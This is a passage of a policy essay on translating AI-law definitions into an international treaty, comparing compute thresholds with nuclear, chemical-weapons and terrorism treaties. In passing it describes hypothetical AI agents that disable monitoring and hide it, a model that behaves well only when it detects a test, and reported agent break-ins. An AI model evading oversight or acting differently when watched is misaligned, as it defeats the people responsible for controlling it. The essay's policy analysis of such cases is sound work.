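The EU's exemption is a narrower alternative because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that sells the same system for policing and for national security still has to comply with the Act. But a rival government could hardly check that a secret military model had no other use, and it might worry most about purely military models, which would be exempt.

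### A treaty that counts chips

One proposal avoids most of these terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would probably kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

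The definitions in *Article II* mostly concern hardware and computation. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if the chips are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work together. Governments would have to keep all such clusters in declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor them. The draft would also ban large training runs.

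| Training compute (FLOP) | Existing EU and US state rules | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No duties based on compute | Allowed without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | No duties based on compute | Government must report the run in advance, and the agency can refuse it |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Basic EU duties if the model is general-purpose | Same, but further training of an existing model is banned |
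| 10^24 to 10^25 | Basic EU duties if the model is general-purpose | Banned |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | EU duties for systemic risk | Banned |
| Above 10^26 | Duties in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 | Banned |

The hardware threshold and the training cap fit together. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at their peak, or half that at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes. Reaching the cap of 10^24 would take them

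10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. An unmonitored cluster is therefore too slow to be a practical way around the main ban. It would need only about five months to reach 10^23, the limit for further training of an existing model, so that limit is easier to evade.

This approach does much better than California's on the first two tests of definability, which are whether readers classify cases the same way and whether somebody can measure the facts. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A developer must count the operations it performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so it can't lower its total by changing the format. Nobody has to forecast deaths, define an expert or agree on which harms matter, and the draft contains no general exemption for governments.

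But some of the difficulty remains. The definition of AI chips may include hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose for AI, and the drafters leave the details to an annex. The definition of a cluster gives 24 H100s "residing in the same building" as an example, so two unrelated companies that each rent space there for 12 chips might jointly own a covered cluster without knowing it.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No safe test could show that a system met this definition. The drafters therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The EU also presumes danger from compute, but it lets a company argue that its model is an exception. The draft's definitions article contains no such right.

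The draft does worst on the third test, whether a term covers what its drafters meant it to cover. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the draft would allow, but it has not caused human extinction. The agency could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but only with a two-thirds vote of its council. The training limits also don't cover misuse of existing models, such as a break-in at a company by an agent running on one.

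A hardware limit also cannot deal with better algorithms, which produce more capable models from the same compute. The drafters therefore add restrictions on research that would improve the methods used to create frontier models. These restrictions might cover a mathematician who develops a faster optimisation technique without having AI in mind. Deciding which research to ban could be as hard as deciding which capabilities are dangerous.

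The draft relies on the agency to settle these questions. In an emergency, the agency's director could change the compute thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes could be enough, so the United States and China could both vote against a change and still have to obey it.

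The council would also decide whether a country had violated the treaty, and it could call for sanctions. As a last resort, governments could use force against data centres on "credible evidence" of prohibited development, including in countries that had not signed, so a dispute about how to count chips could lead to an air strike.

This makes the fourth test, whether other parties would accept the wording, very hard to pass. The draft's cap is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. A government would accept it only if it already believed that superintelligence was an urgent threat to everyone, and such a government might need little persuading about definitions.

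### Agreement on procedures

A more optimistic argument for reusing domestic law rests on the wide agreement about procedures that CSIS found. Caroli and Mehta think this convergence suggests a path towards harmonising frontier AI laws internationally. They also cite researchers at Oxford who found that companies' own frameworks align considerably with the EU's Code of Practice.

The American laws would make this easier in some respects. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. California and New York can each accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. If the United States joined a treaty and Congress passed a law to carry it out, the two states might not have to rewrite their incident rules.

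But the same comparison found much less agreement on scope, and a prohibition would need that agreement. Two governments can both require companies to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" while defining the term differently, but they would have to agree on which models are catastrophically risky before both could enforce a ban on them.

The history of the state bills also suggests that agreement came partly from dropping the more demanding measures. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53 gained mandatory outside evaluations in July 2025 and lost them before it passed. Illinois did keep a mandatory audit, but CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator.

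The convergence is therefore decent evidence for a treaty on disclosure. Such a treaty could require each government to tell other governments about serious incidents and to make its largest developers publish safety frameworks. Domestic wording might be good enough for this if the definition of an incident were broader than California's, because the main consequence of mistakes would again be paperwork. The treaty could also be useful, because a government whose hospitals or banks faced attack by another country's AI agents would want to be told before it discovered the attack itself.

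The campaign for red lines calls for prohibitions, which the convergence supports much less. The convergence also involves only some of the governments that would have to sign. The comparison left out China, and CSIS notes that the Global South had almost no voice in the process that produced the common measures.

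## How earlier treaties handled hard definitions

Four earlier negotiations over hard definitions bear closely on AI. States that had defined terrorism in their own law could not agree on a general treaty about it. Governments did agree on a numerical limit for nuclear tests, a definition of chemical weapons and, in 2024, a definition of an AI system.

| Treaty | Term to define | Main dispute | Result | Nearest AI counterpart |
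|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN comprehensive convention on terrorism | A terrorist act | Whose acts to exempt | Still a draft, 30 years after India proposed it | Exemptions for governments |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | The largest permitted nuclear test | How to measure a test | New measurement rules, then ratification in 1990 | Compute thresholds |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | A chemical weapon | Which chemicals to list, and what police may use | A test of purpose, plus lists that the parties can amend | Dangerous capabilities |
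| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | An AI system | Duties on private companies | Agreed wording with flexible duties, not yet in force | Terms that set a law's scope |

### Terrorism

Terrorism is the most direct test of whether a definition that works in domestic law will work in a treaty. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 covers acts including serious violence and serious damage to property, if they are meant to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Critics call this too broad, but British courts apply it. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that it covers even insurgents who attack soldiers in a foreign civil war.

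India proposed a comprehensive UN convention in 1996, as Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN* recounts. The convention was supposed to fill the gaps left by 12 narrower treaties, according to UN News' *Exemptions hold up drafting of UN comprehensive anti-terrorism treaty*. By early 2002 delegates had provisionally agreed on most of its 27 articles. The definition of terrorism in Article 2 was formally still open, but an account of the talks by the United Nations suggests that a deal depended mainly on Article 18, which exempts certain people's activities from the convention. Delegates disagreed about three pieces of wording:

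- **"Armed forces" or "parties".** One version exempted the activities of "armed forces" during a conflict, and the other exempted those of the "parties" to it. A party can be a rebel or liberation movement, so the second version would have exempted more non-state fighters.
- **Foreign occupation.** Some states wanted the exemption to mention occupation explicitly, which would have protected people who fight an occupying army.
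- **"Governed by" or "in conformity with".** This concerned what a state's military does as part of its official duties. One version exempted activities that international law governs, and the other exempted only activities that conform to it.

The third dispute affects whether the convention covers abuses by soldiers in peacetime. Suppose an air force bombs a village in peacetime to frighten the inhabitants into handing over a dissident. International human rights law governs the bombing and forbids it. Under the first version, the convention wouldn't apply to the pilots, because human rights law already does, even though they broke it. Under the second, they could be terrorists. Human Rights Watch (2001) warned that the draft might leave some peacetime abuses by soldiers outside both the law of war and the convention.

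These disputes are all about what the convention should cover, not what a terrorist act looks like. The delegates could have agreed on every fact about the bombed village and still disagreed about whether to include it.

States had already agreed on a working definition of a terrorist act. The committee drafting the comprehensive convention had produced three narrower treaties that the General Assembly adopted, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page. One of these, the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, defines the acts that people may not fund. It covers offences under nine earlier treaties, on subjects such as hijacking and hostage-taking. It also covers any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or others taking no active part in an armed conflict, if the purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international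 organisation to do something. More than 180 states have joined the convention.

The definition did not end the disagreement. When Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined, they declared that armed struggle against foreign occupation was not terrorism under the convention, and several other governments objected. The convention could still work because it is narrow and mainly obliges states to prosecute people who give money to terrorists. Similarly, states accepted the "governed by" exemption for their militaries in a 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, but could not agree to it in a treaty meant to cover all terrorism.

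The comprehensive convention on terrorism is still a draft. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a counter-terrorism review that urged states to "make every effort" to adopt the convention, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*. India was still pressing for its adoption in October.

The AI laws contain exemptions of both kinds. California's exclusion for "lawful" federal activity resembles the "in conformity with" version, because an unlawful operation would lose the exemption. The EU AI Act's exclusion for purely military systems is closer to the "governed by" version, because it applies whether or not the military uses the system lawfully. Negotiators could therefore agree on which hacking abilities are dangerous and still spend years arguing over whether an army's cyber unit may have them.

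The comparison with terrorism probably overstates the difficulty in one respect. Much of the argument about terrorism concerns whether some non-state groups are fighting for a just cause, and states are unlikely to demand an exemption for frontier models built by liberation movements. They would still argue about whether the definition should cover their own forces.

### The nuclear test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a much clearer definition. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that, from March 31, 1976, they would not carry out underground nuclear weapon tests "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", according to the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT.

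The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining and practical constraints. Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes a hurried negotiation before a summit that July. The American side was moving toward a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, though some of its delegates wanted a higher one, and the Soviet side revealed little about its position. The United States already limited the size of its Nevada tests in practice, because large ones shook buildings in Las Vegas. Nothing about a weapon changes at 150 kilotons, which is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was arbitrary but usable, like the compute threshold of 10^26.

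The trouble was measurement. The treaty left each side to check the other with its own "national technical means", which in practice meant seismometers a long way from the explosion. Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the shock, using a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a depends on the local rock. Later estimates put a at about 4.05 for the American site in Nevada and 4.45 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the colder, harder rock under the site carries seismic waves better. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore have registered at about

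4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) ≈ 6.08.

An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

Y = 10^((6.08 − 4.05) ÷ 0.75) ≈ 510 kilotons,

and would report a gross violation of the treaty by a country that had kept to it. American analysts knew that they had to correct for the rock, but they disagreed for years about how much.

By 1984 the Senate had still not approved the treaty, although both countries had promised to observe it. That year *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Soviet Union of violations and said that the treaty gave no guarantee of verification. The Reagan administration also thought a violation likely, but in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

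As a partial remedy, the treaty's protocol required the two sides to exchange data about the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have helped each side calibrate its formula. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and the Americans who doubted the measurements did not want to ratify.

In 1988 the two governments got around this with a joint experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, using a cable in a hole near the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable showed the yield. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of these experiments led to ratification on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after the treaty was signed. Under a new protocol, each side could measure the other's tests at close range if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons.

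A compute treaty could run into the same problem. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Governments may not want to ratify before they can check each other, but they may also not want to open their data centres before they ratify. A joint trial might help here too. Each government could let the other's engineers measure a training run of known size before either accepted a limit.

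The nuclear negotiators also handled small errors more sensibly than a bare threshold would, by recording an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. This suits rivals better than a fixed 30% margin, because a government that used the allowance every time would no longer appear to be making mistakes.

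The two countries also had to close a loophole. Both had programmes for using nuclear explosions in peaceful projects such as digging canals, and these explosions could teach engineers something about weapons. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to all nuclear explosions outside the declared weapons test sites. Inspectors could therefore tell which treaty applied from an explosion's location, without having to work out its purpose. According to the treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, a group of explosions could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify and measure each one, and the total could never exceed 1.5 megatons (1,500 kilotons).

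AI developers could split up their work in a similar way. Suppose a company trains ten specialist models with 2 × 10^25 operations each and sells them as one system that passes each question to the right specialist. The total is 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold, but no single model exceeds the threshold. SB 53 has no explicit rule for adding up the operations used to train separate models. A treaty could copy the nuclear rule by letting governments train such groups of models only if inspectors could measure every training run, and by capping the total operations for each group.

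The parallel between yield and compute fails in several ways. A large underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so inspectors would need access to chips, power records and company logs. Unlike an explosion, which is over in an instant, training can also continue for months after a developer releases the model.

Yield is also a more stable measure than compute. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974, so a treaty limiting yield could take 16 years to be ratified and still restrict what its negotiators intended. Compute thresholds become outdated much faster, so a limit on compute might be obsolete before it took effect.

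### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention could not define chemical weapons by a numerical threshold, because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The "types and quantities" must also be consistent with that purpose. A laboratory can keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but 20 tonnes would be far more than that purpose requires.

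The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Their annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The lists determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors can visit routinely. Chlorine is on none of them, because factories and waterworks use so much of it. Dropping it on people still violates the convention, and international investigators concluded that Syrian forces had done so.

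The lists had a serious gap for two decades because they omitted Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Governments therefore did not have to declare them as listed chemicals. In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The general definition already made that use illegal.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them that October (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, administers the convention. The three countries used a simplified procedure for technical changes, which does not require every country to ratify an amendment. Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned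 list*. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019).

Chemistry World reported that the decisions added five families of chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled list, the first additions since the convention took effect in 1997. They came into force on June 7, 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. That is quick for a treaty with 193 parties, one of which had initially objected.

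The general definition also has a weak point, which is its exception for toxic chemicals used for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The exception clearly covers tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas that killed more than 100 hostages, and governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that it did not cover spraying drugs of this kind into the air. The convention gave them a forum to settle the question, but doing so took almost two decades.

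The test of purpose would be the harder part to copy for AI. Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it intends its model for permitted purposes. The same model can draft a cover letter or help with a nerve agent, and there is no suspicious quantity to look for. OpenAI had no hostile purpose in testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a definition based on purpose would have missed them. Such a definition would work better for specialised systems, such as a model built only to design toxins.

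The lists look more promising. An AI treaty could have an annex of dangerous capabilities, with a test for each, that a technical body could update through a simplified procedure. The EU's Annex XIII, which the Commission can amend, is a rough domestic equivalent. But a chemist can identify a listed compound by its structure, and a second laboratory with the same sample should get the same answer. The 2019 additions cover even variants that nobody has made, by describing a family's common structure and allowing side chains of up to ten carbon atoms. A capability has no such structure, and whether it appears depends on how the tester prompts the model, what software surrounds it and whether the model performs to its full ability. A developer might also release several generations of models in the twenty months before a new entry took effect.

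The convention's combination of the two parts would be worth copying even if neither transfers perfectly. If a chemical is missing from the lists, the prohibition still applies, and the omission affects only routine declarations and inspections. California's definition of a critical safety incident has no such fallback, which is why it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A treaty could require governments to report any serious loss of control and use a list only to decide which cases need a report within hours.

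### A treaty definition of AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments (Council of Europe, 2024).

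The drafters took this wording from the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023, partly to harmonise the terms that different governments use, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The EU AI Act's definition closely matches it. This is the best example of what people hope domestic definitions can achieve, since nearly the same words now appear in an international recommendation, a binding regulation and a treaty.

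The definition only determines what the convention can cover. It includes a spam filter as well as the most powerful model in the world, without classifying either as dangerous. The drafters said they did not intend to give the term a universal meaning, and they let each party specify it further in domestic law without narrowing its scope. Readers might disagree about whether a simple statistical program "infers" anything, but a mistake would rarely matter, because the duties vary with the severity and probability of harm.

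The harder bargaining was over those duties. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that early versions applied directly to private companies as well as public authorities, and gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. Both features were gone from the July 2023 draft. States' negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders can't establish exactly which states insisted on which changes, although civil-society groups blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text.

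In the final version, each party must address the risks from private companies but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to these companies, while Ukraine has said that it will take "other appropriate measures". The two governments therefore accept the same definition of an AI system but not the same duties for the companies that build one.

The convention excludes much of what a treaty on dangerous AI would need to cover. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet made available, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters avoided the dispute that has held up the terrorism convention largely by letting governments exclude their military and security uses.

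The convention does not prohibit any AI system or use. Under Article 16, each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that assesses such a use and decides against a ban has complied with this clause, even if another party bans the same use.

Even with these concessions, ratification has been slow. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three.

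## Whether the terms survive translation

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has authentic texts in English and French, meaning that each version is legally binding in its own right. A treaty between the United States and China would need authentic texts in at least English and Chinese. A treaty negotiated at the United Nations would normally have six, adding Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish.

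### The rule for treaties in several languages

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties, has a rule for versions that differ. China is a party. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 33, an interpreter should:

1. Give every authentic text equal authority, unless the parties have agreed that one prevails.
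2. Presume that each term has the same meaning in every text.
3. If a comparison shows a difference, try to remove it by ordinary interpretation, using the context, the treaty's purpose and, where necessary, the negotiating record.
4. If a difference remains, adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

Scholars doubt how much this helps. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that the article provides "a mere veneer of certainty". *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* describes a "vacuum of practical guidance" on when to compare texts and how to reconcile them. In practice, tribunals often prefer the clearer text or the one in the language they know best, according to *Article 37*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, which has six authentic texts.

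The International Court of Justice had to reconcile two texts in a case about an execution. In 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told about his right to consular help. Germany sued the United States, and on March 3 the Court issued an order that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution until the case was over. Arizona executed him the same day. The United States later argued that such orders were not binding.

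In *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether provisional measures under Article 41 of its Statute were binding. In the English text, the Court may indicate measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. In the French text, the measures "doivent être prises", or must be taken. The Court resolved the difference by looking at the Statute's purpose. The Court exists to settle disputes, and it could not do so if one side were free to destroy the rights at stake before the judgment. It therefore held that its orders were binding. The question had been open for 56 years, since both texts came into force in 1945.

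Purpose would be a weaker guide for an AI treaty. Its preamble would probably commit the parties to preventing catastrophes and sharing the benefits of AI. A government that wanted to read a prohibition narrowly could cite the aim of sharing benefits, while its rival could cite the aim of preventing catastrophes. The LaGrand dispute also reached a court because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights, and they might not accept it for disputes about frontier AI.

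### Twenty-four versions of the AI Act

The EU AI Act is a larger test of translation, because it is equally authentic in 24 languages. In *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, Stefaan van der Jeught (2025) explains how the Court of Justice deals with differences between versions. The Court held in its 1982 CILFIT judgment that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, and that even when they agree, a legal concept may mean something different in EU law than in a member state's law. When versions conflict, the Court looks at the purpose and general scheme of the rules. The English version has no priority, although officials draft most EU laws in English.

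National courts could never realistically compare all 24 language versions in every case, and in 2021 the Court relaxed the duty to do so. National courts of last instance need not examine every version, but they must bear in mind any differences they know about.

Corrections to the AI Act affect 11 of its 24 language versions. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) lists errors in nine versions. The Council circulated further corrections to the Dutch and Slovenian versions in December 2025 and to the Czech version in March 2026. Some corrections are only grammatical, but others change who or what the law covers.

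| Version | Subject | Meaning as first published | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Biometric categorisation system | Covers a system if it is a necessary, ancillary part of another commercial service | Covers a system unless it is such a part |
| Hungarian | Serious incident | Serious unexpected event | Serious incident |
| Swedish | Provider | Includes someone who has an AI system and puts it on the market | Includes someone who has an AI system developed and puts it on the market |
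| Slovenian | High-impact capabilities, in two recitals and Annex XIII | Capabilities with high effectiveness | Capabilities with great impact |
| Slovenian | General-purpose AI model | Must show significant general usefulness | Must show significant generality |
| Czech | Keeping logs of high-risk systems | A duty of users | A duty of providers |
| Dutch | Online spaces, in a recital about public places | Covered, because they are not physical spaces | Not covered, because they are not physical spaces |

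The German text omitted "nicht" ("not"), which reversed the definition. Read literally, the definition covered a shop's filter for trying on glasses but not a stand-alone system that sorted people by race. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) restored the word on October 9, 2025, 15 months after the Act's publication. By then the Act's ban on certain biometric categorisation systems had applied for eight months.

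The Hungarian error affected the duty to report incidents. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks in advance, so a company that had predicted an accident could have argued that the accident was not "unexpected" and did not have to be reported.

Corrections can contain mistakes too. One item in the Slovenian document replaces the old term for high-impact capabilities throughout Recital 111, but another item's new version of a sentence in that recital still contains the old term.

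*The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) describes a later case in which two Romanian companies relied on a faulty version of a state aid regulation. The regulation let small companies less than three years old receive aid even if they were in financial difficulty. The Romanian version said "at least" three years, and the two companies, which were 13 and 18 years old, each received about €1,945. In October 2025 the Court held that the correction applied retroactively, but that the companies could keep the money because the Romanian text had been clear and they had no reason to check the other language versions.

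This is a fair way to treat a small company, but it would be harder to accept in arms control. A government that had trained a prohibited model while relying on a faulty text could make the same argument, and its rivals could not take away its knowledge of how to train the model.

The AI Act is still a fairly encouraging example. Its main definitions work in 24 languages, and most of the known errors are plain slips that nobody has a reason to defend. But the EU has professional lawyer-linguists, a shared court and a quick correction procedure. Member states had eight days to comment on the German correction. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, by contrast, the custodian of a treaty can correct an error on its own only if no party objects in time, so a government that benefited from a mistranslation could block such a correction.

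### Safety, security and control in Chinese

The English and Chinese versions of the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations between the United States and China differ on Taiwan. In the English version, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses the same verb, *chengren* (承认), for both. American officials said they would go by the English. The difference probably helped the two governments to agree, but inspectors couldn't apply a compute limit that meant different things in the two languages.

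For AI, the most troublesome word is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The official English translation of China's AI Safety Governance Framework uses "safety" in the title, as does Geopolitechs' account, but CADE Project's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security". The two accounts also translate the framework's stated aim differently, as AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" or "secure, trustworthy, and controllable".

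Suppose a treaty required governments to report every serious "AI safety incident", and the Chinese text used *anquan*, which means both safety and security. An American official would probably think of an AI agent escaping its developer's control. A Chinese official could also include a chatbot leaking state secrets or a model spreading prohibited political content. Each government could then accuse the other of failing to report incidents.

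Translators have already found ways to distinguish safety from security in languages that use one everyday word for both. In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *he anquan* (核安全) for nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, and *he anbao* (核安保) for nuclear security, which concerns theft and sabotage. In Russian and Spanish, the agency adds adjectives to the shared word. Negotiators on AI could do the same, although older usage can persist. The Chinese government continued to use *he anquan* in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits.

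"Frontier" has a standard Chinese translation, *qianyan* (前沿), the leading edge of a field. China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 used the word for seven areas of science and technology, one of which was AI as a whole. A reader who knew that usage might take "frontier AI" to mean AI in general, so the Chinese text would need its own definition with a numerical threshold, like California's.

"Loss of control" is usually translated into Chinese as *shikong* (失控), which also describes a skidding car or a spreading fire. The two characters mean "lose" and "control" and don't specify who has lost control of what. This helps to explain how China's framework can use one term for both escaped AI systems and the spread of weapons knowledge. A treaty could avoid the confusion by always stating who is meant to control what.

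The related word "controllable", *kekong* (可控), often appears in Chinese technology policy in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", which describes technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A promise to keep AI controllable could therefore also be read as a promise not to depend on foreign suppliers for it.

"Systemic risk" has an exact Chinese equivalent, *xitongxing fengxian* (系统性风险), but Chinese officials know the phrase mainly from finance, where it means a crisis that spreads from one bank to others. The EU's term depends on a special definition in the AI Act, which a literal translation would not convey.

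### One clause in three languages

In AGORA's copy of the law, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a translator would first have to choose a verb for "evading".

In Chinese, *taobi* (逃避) suggests deliberate avoidance, and China's customs law uses it for people who evade customs supervision. *Tuoli* (脱离) means to become separated from something, with or without intent. The choice in French is similar. *Se soustraire à* suggests deliberate evasion, and the French tax code uses it to define tax fraud. *Échapper à* can describe a person who escapes or a situation that gets out of hand.

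With the standard words for the other terms, a Chinese version could read 逃避其前沿开发者或者使用者的控制, and a French one "se soustraire au contrôle de son développeur de pointe ou de son utilisateur". The table shows how the verb could affect three cases. No court has interpreted any of these phrases, so the table's answers are only likely readings.

| Verb | An agent disables monitoring and hides it | An agent reaches the internet through a configuration error and hides nothing | Thieves take over a company's AI tool |
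|---|---|---|---|
| English: evade | Covered | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Chinese: *taobi* | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Chinese: *tuoli* | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| French: *se soustraire à* | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| French: *échapper à* | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |

The configuration error resembles Anthropic's four break-ins in 2026, so the choice of verb could decide whether a treaty covered such real incidents. If the Chinese text used *taobi* and the French used *échapper à*, a tribunal would have to reconcile them under Article 33. It might well choose the wider meaning, because the clause is meant to prevent dangerous losses of control, though a government defending its own laboratory would argue for the narrower one.

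The noun causes trouble in French too. *Contrôle* can mean control, but also a check or an inspection, as in a passport check. The French version of the AI Act translates "human oversight" as *contrôle humain*. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, but otherwise does whatever its user asks. It has arguably evaded a *contrôle*, although nobody has lost control of it in the English sense.

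In the Chinese version, "frontier" could seem to describe the user as well as the developer. Naming the user first would remove that reading. The usual official word for "user" is *shiyongzhe* (使用者), which China's Interim Measures define as organisations and individuals that use a generative AI service to produce content. The definition does not require them to have permission, so thieves who hijack a tool could count as its users. That would weaken the case for covering something like the Binance theft.

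All of these problems can be solved. The treaty could define "evading control" as any operation outside limits the developer has set, whether or not the model intended it, and translators could render that fairly reliably. But negotiators would first have to decide whether to cover accidents and hijackings. If they avoided that decision in English by using California's wording, translators would have to make it when choosing a verb.

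### Numbers and adjectives

A threshold of 10^26 operations means the same in every language, though it can be misprinted. The Council's 2025 corrections to the AI Act reprinted the compute threshold in Irish, Slovak and Swedish, apparently to fix how the exponent appeared. Such errors are easy to spot, because 10^25 printed without the superscript would set the threshold at 1,025 operations, which a phone performs in less than a millionth of a second.

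The words around a number need more care. California's casualty threshold is "more than 50" people. The most common Chinese legal phrase for a minimum, *yishang* (以上), includes the number itself, so *50 ren yishang* means 50 or more. The right word is *chaoguo* (超过), which excludes the number under China's Civil Code. In French, *un billion* is a thousand times larger than an American billion, so the one-billion-dollar property threshold has to be written as *un milliard de dollars*. A careful translator would get both right, and anyone could check the result.

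There is no such check for "materially contribute". In Chinese, "materially" could become *shizhixing* (实质性), "in substance", or *zhongda* (重大), "major", the usual word for "material" information in securities law. If a model's advice saved a bomb-maker one week out of ten, that might be a contribution of substance but not a major one. The French *matériellement* can mean "physically", so a careless translation might seem to require the model to supply equipment. The verb also needs care, because the everyday Chinese noun for a contribution, *gongxian* (贡献), normally refers to something praiseworthy.

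"Foreseeable" is easy to translate, as *ke yujian* (可预见) in Chinese and *prévisible* in French, and both countries' laws use the concept to decide liability. But matching words may refer to different legal concepts, a difficulty the Court of Justice described in CILFIT. Judges in each country would apply their own case law on who should have foreseen what.

"Meaningful human oversight" combines both problems. Chinese has a literal equivalent for "meaningful", *you yiyi* (有意义), but it is as vague as the English. Diplomats at UN talks on autonomous weapons have argued for years over a similar phrase, "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while China called such concepts too general in a 2018 position paper and asked for clarification. The two governments understood the phrase well enough but didn't agree on how much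 human involvement it should require.

### Joint glossaries

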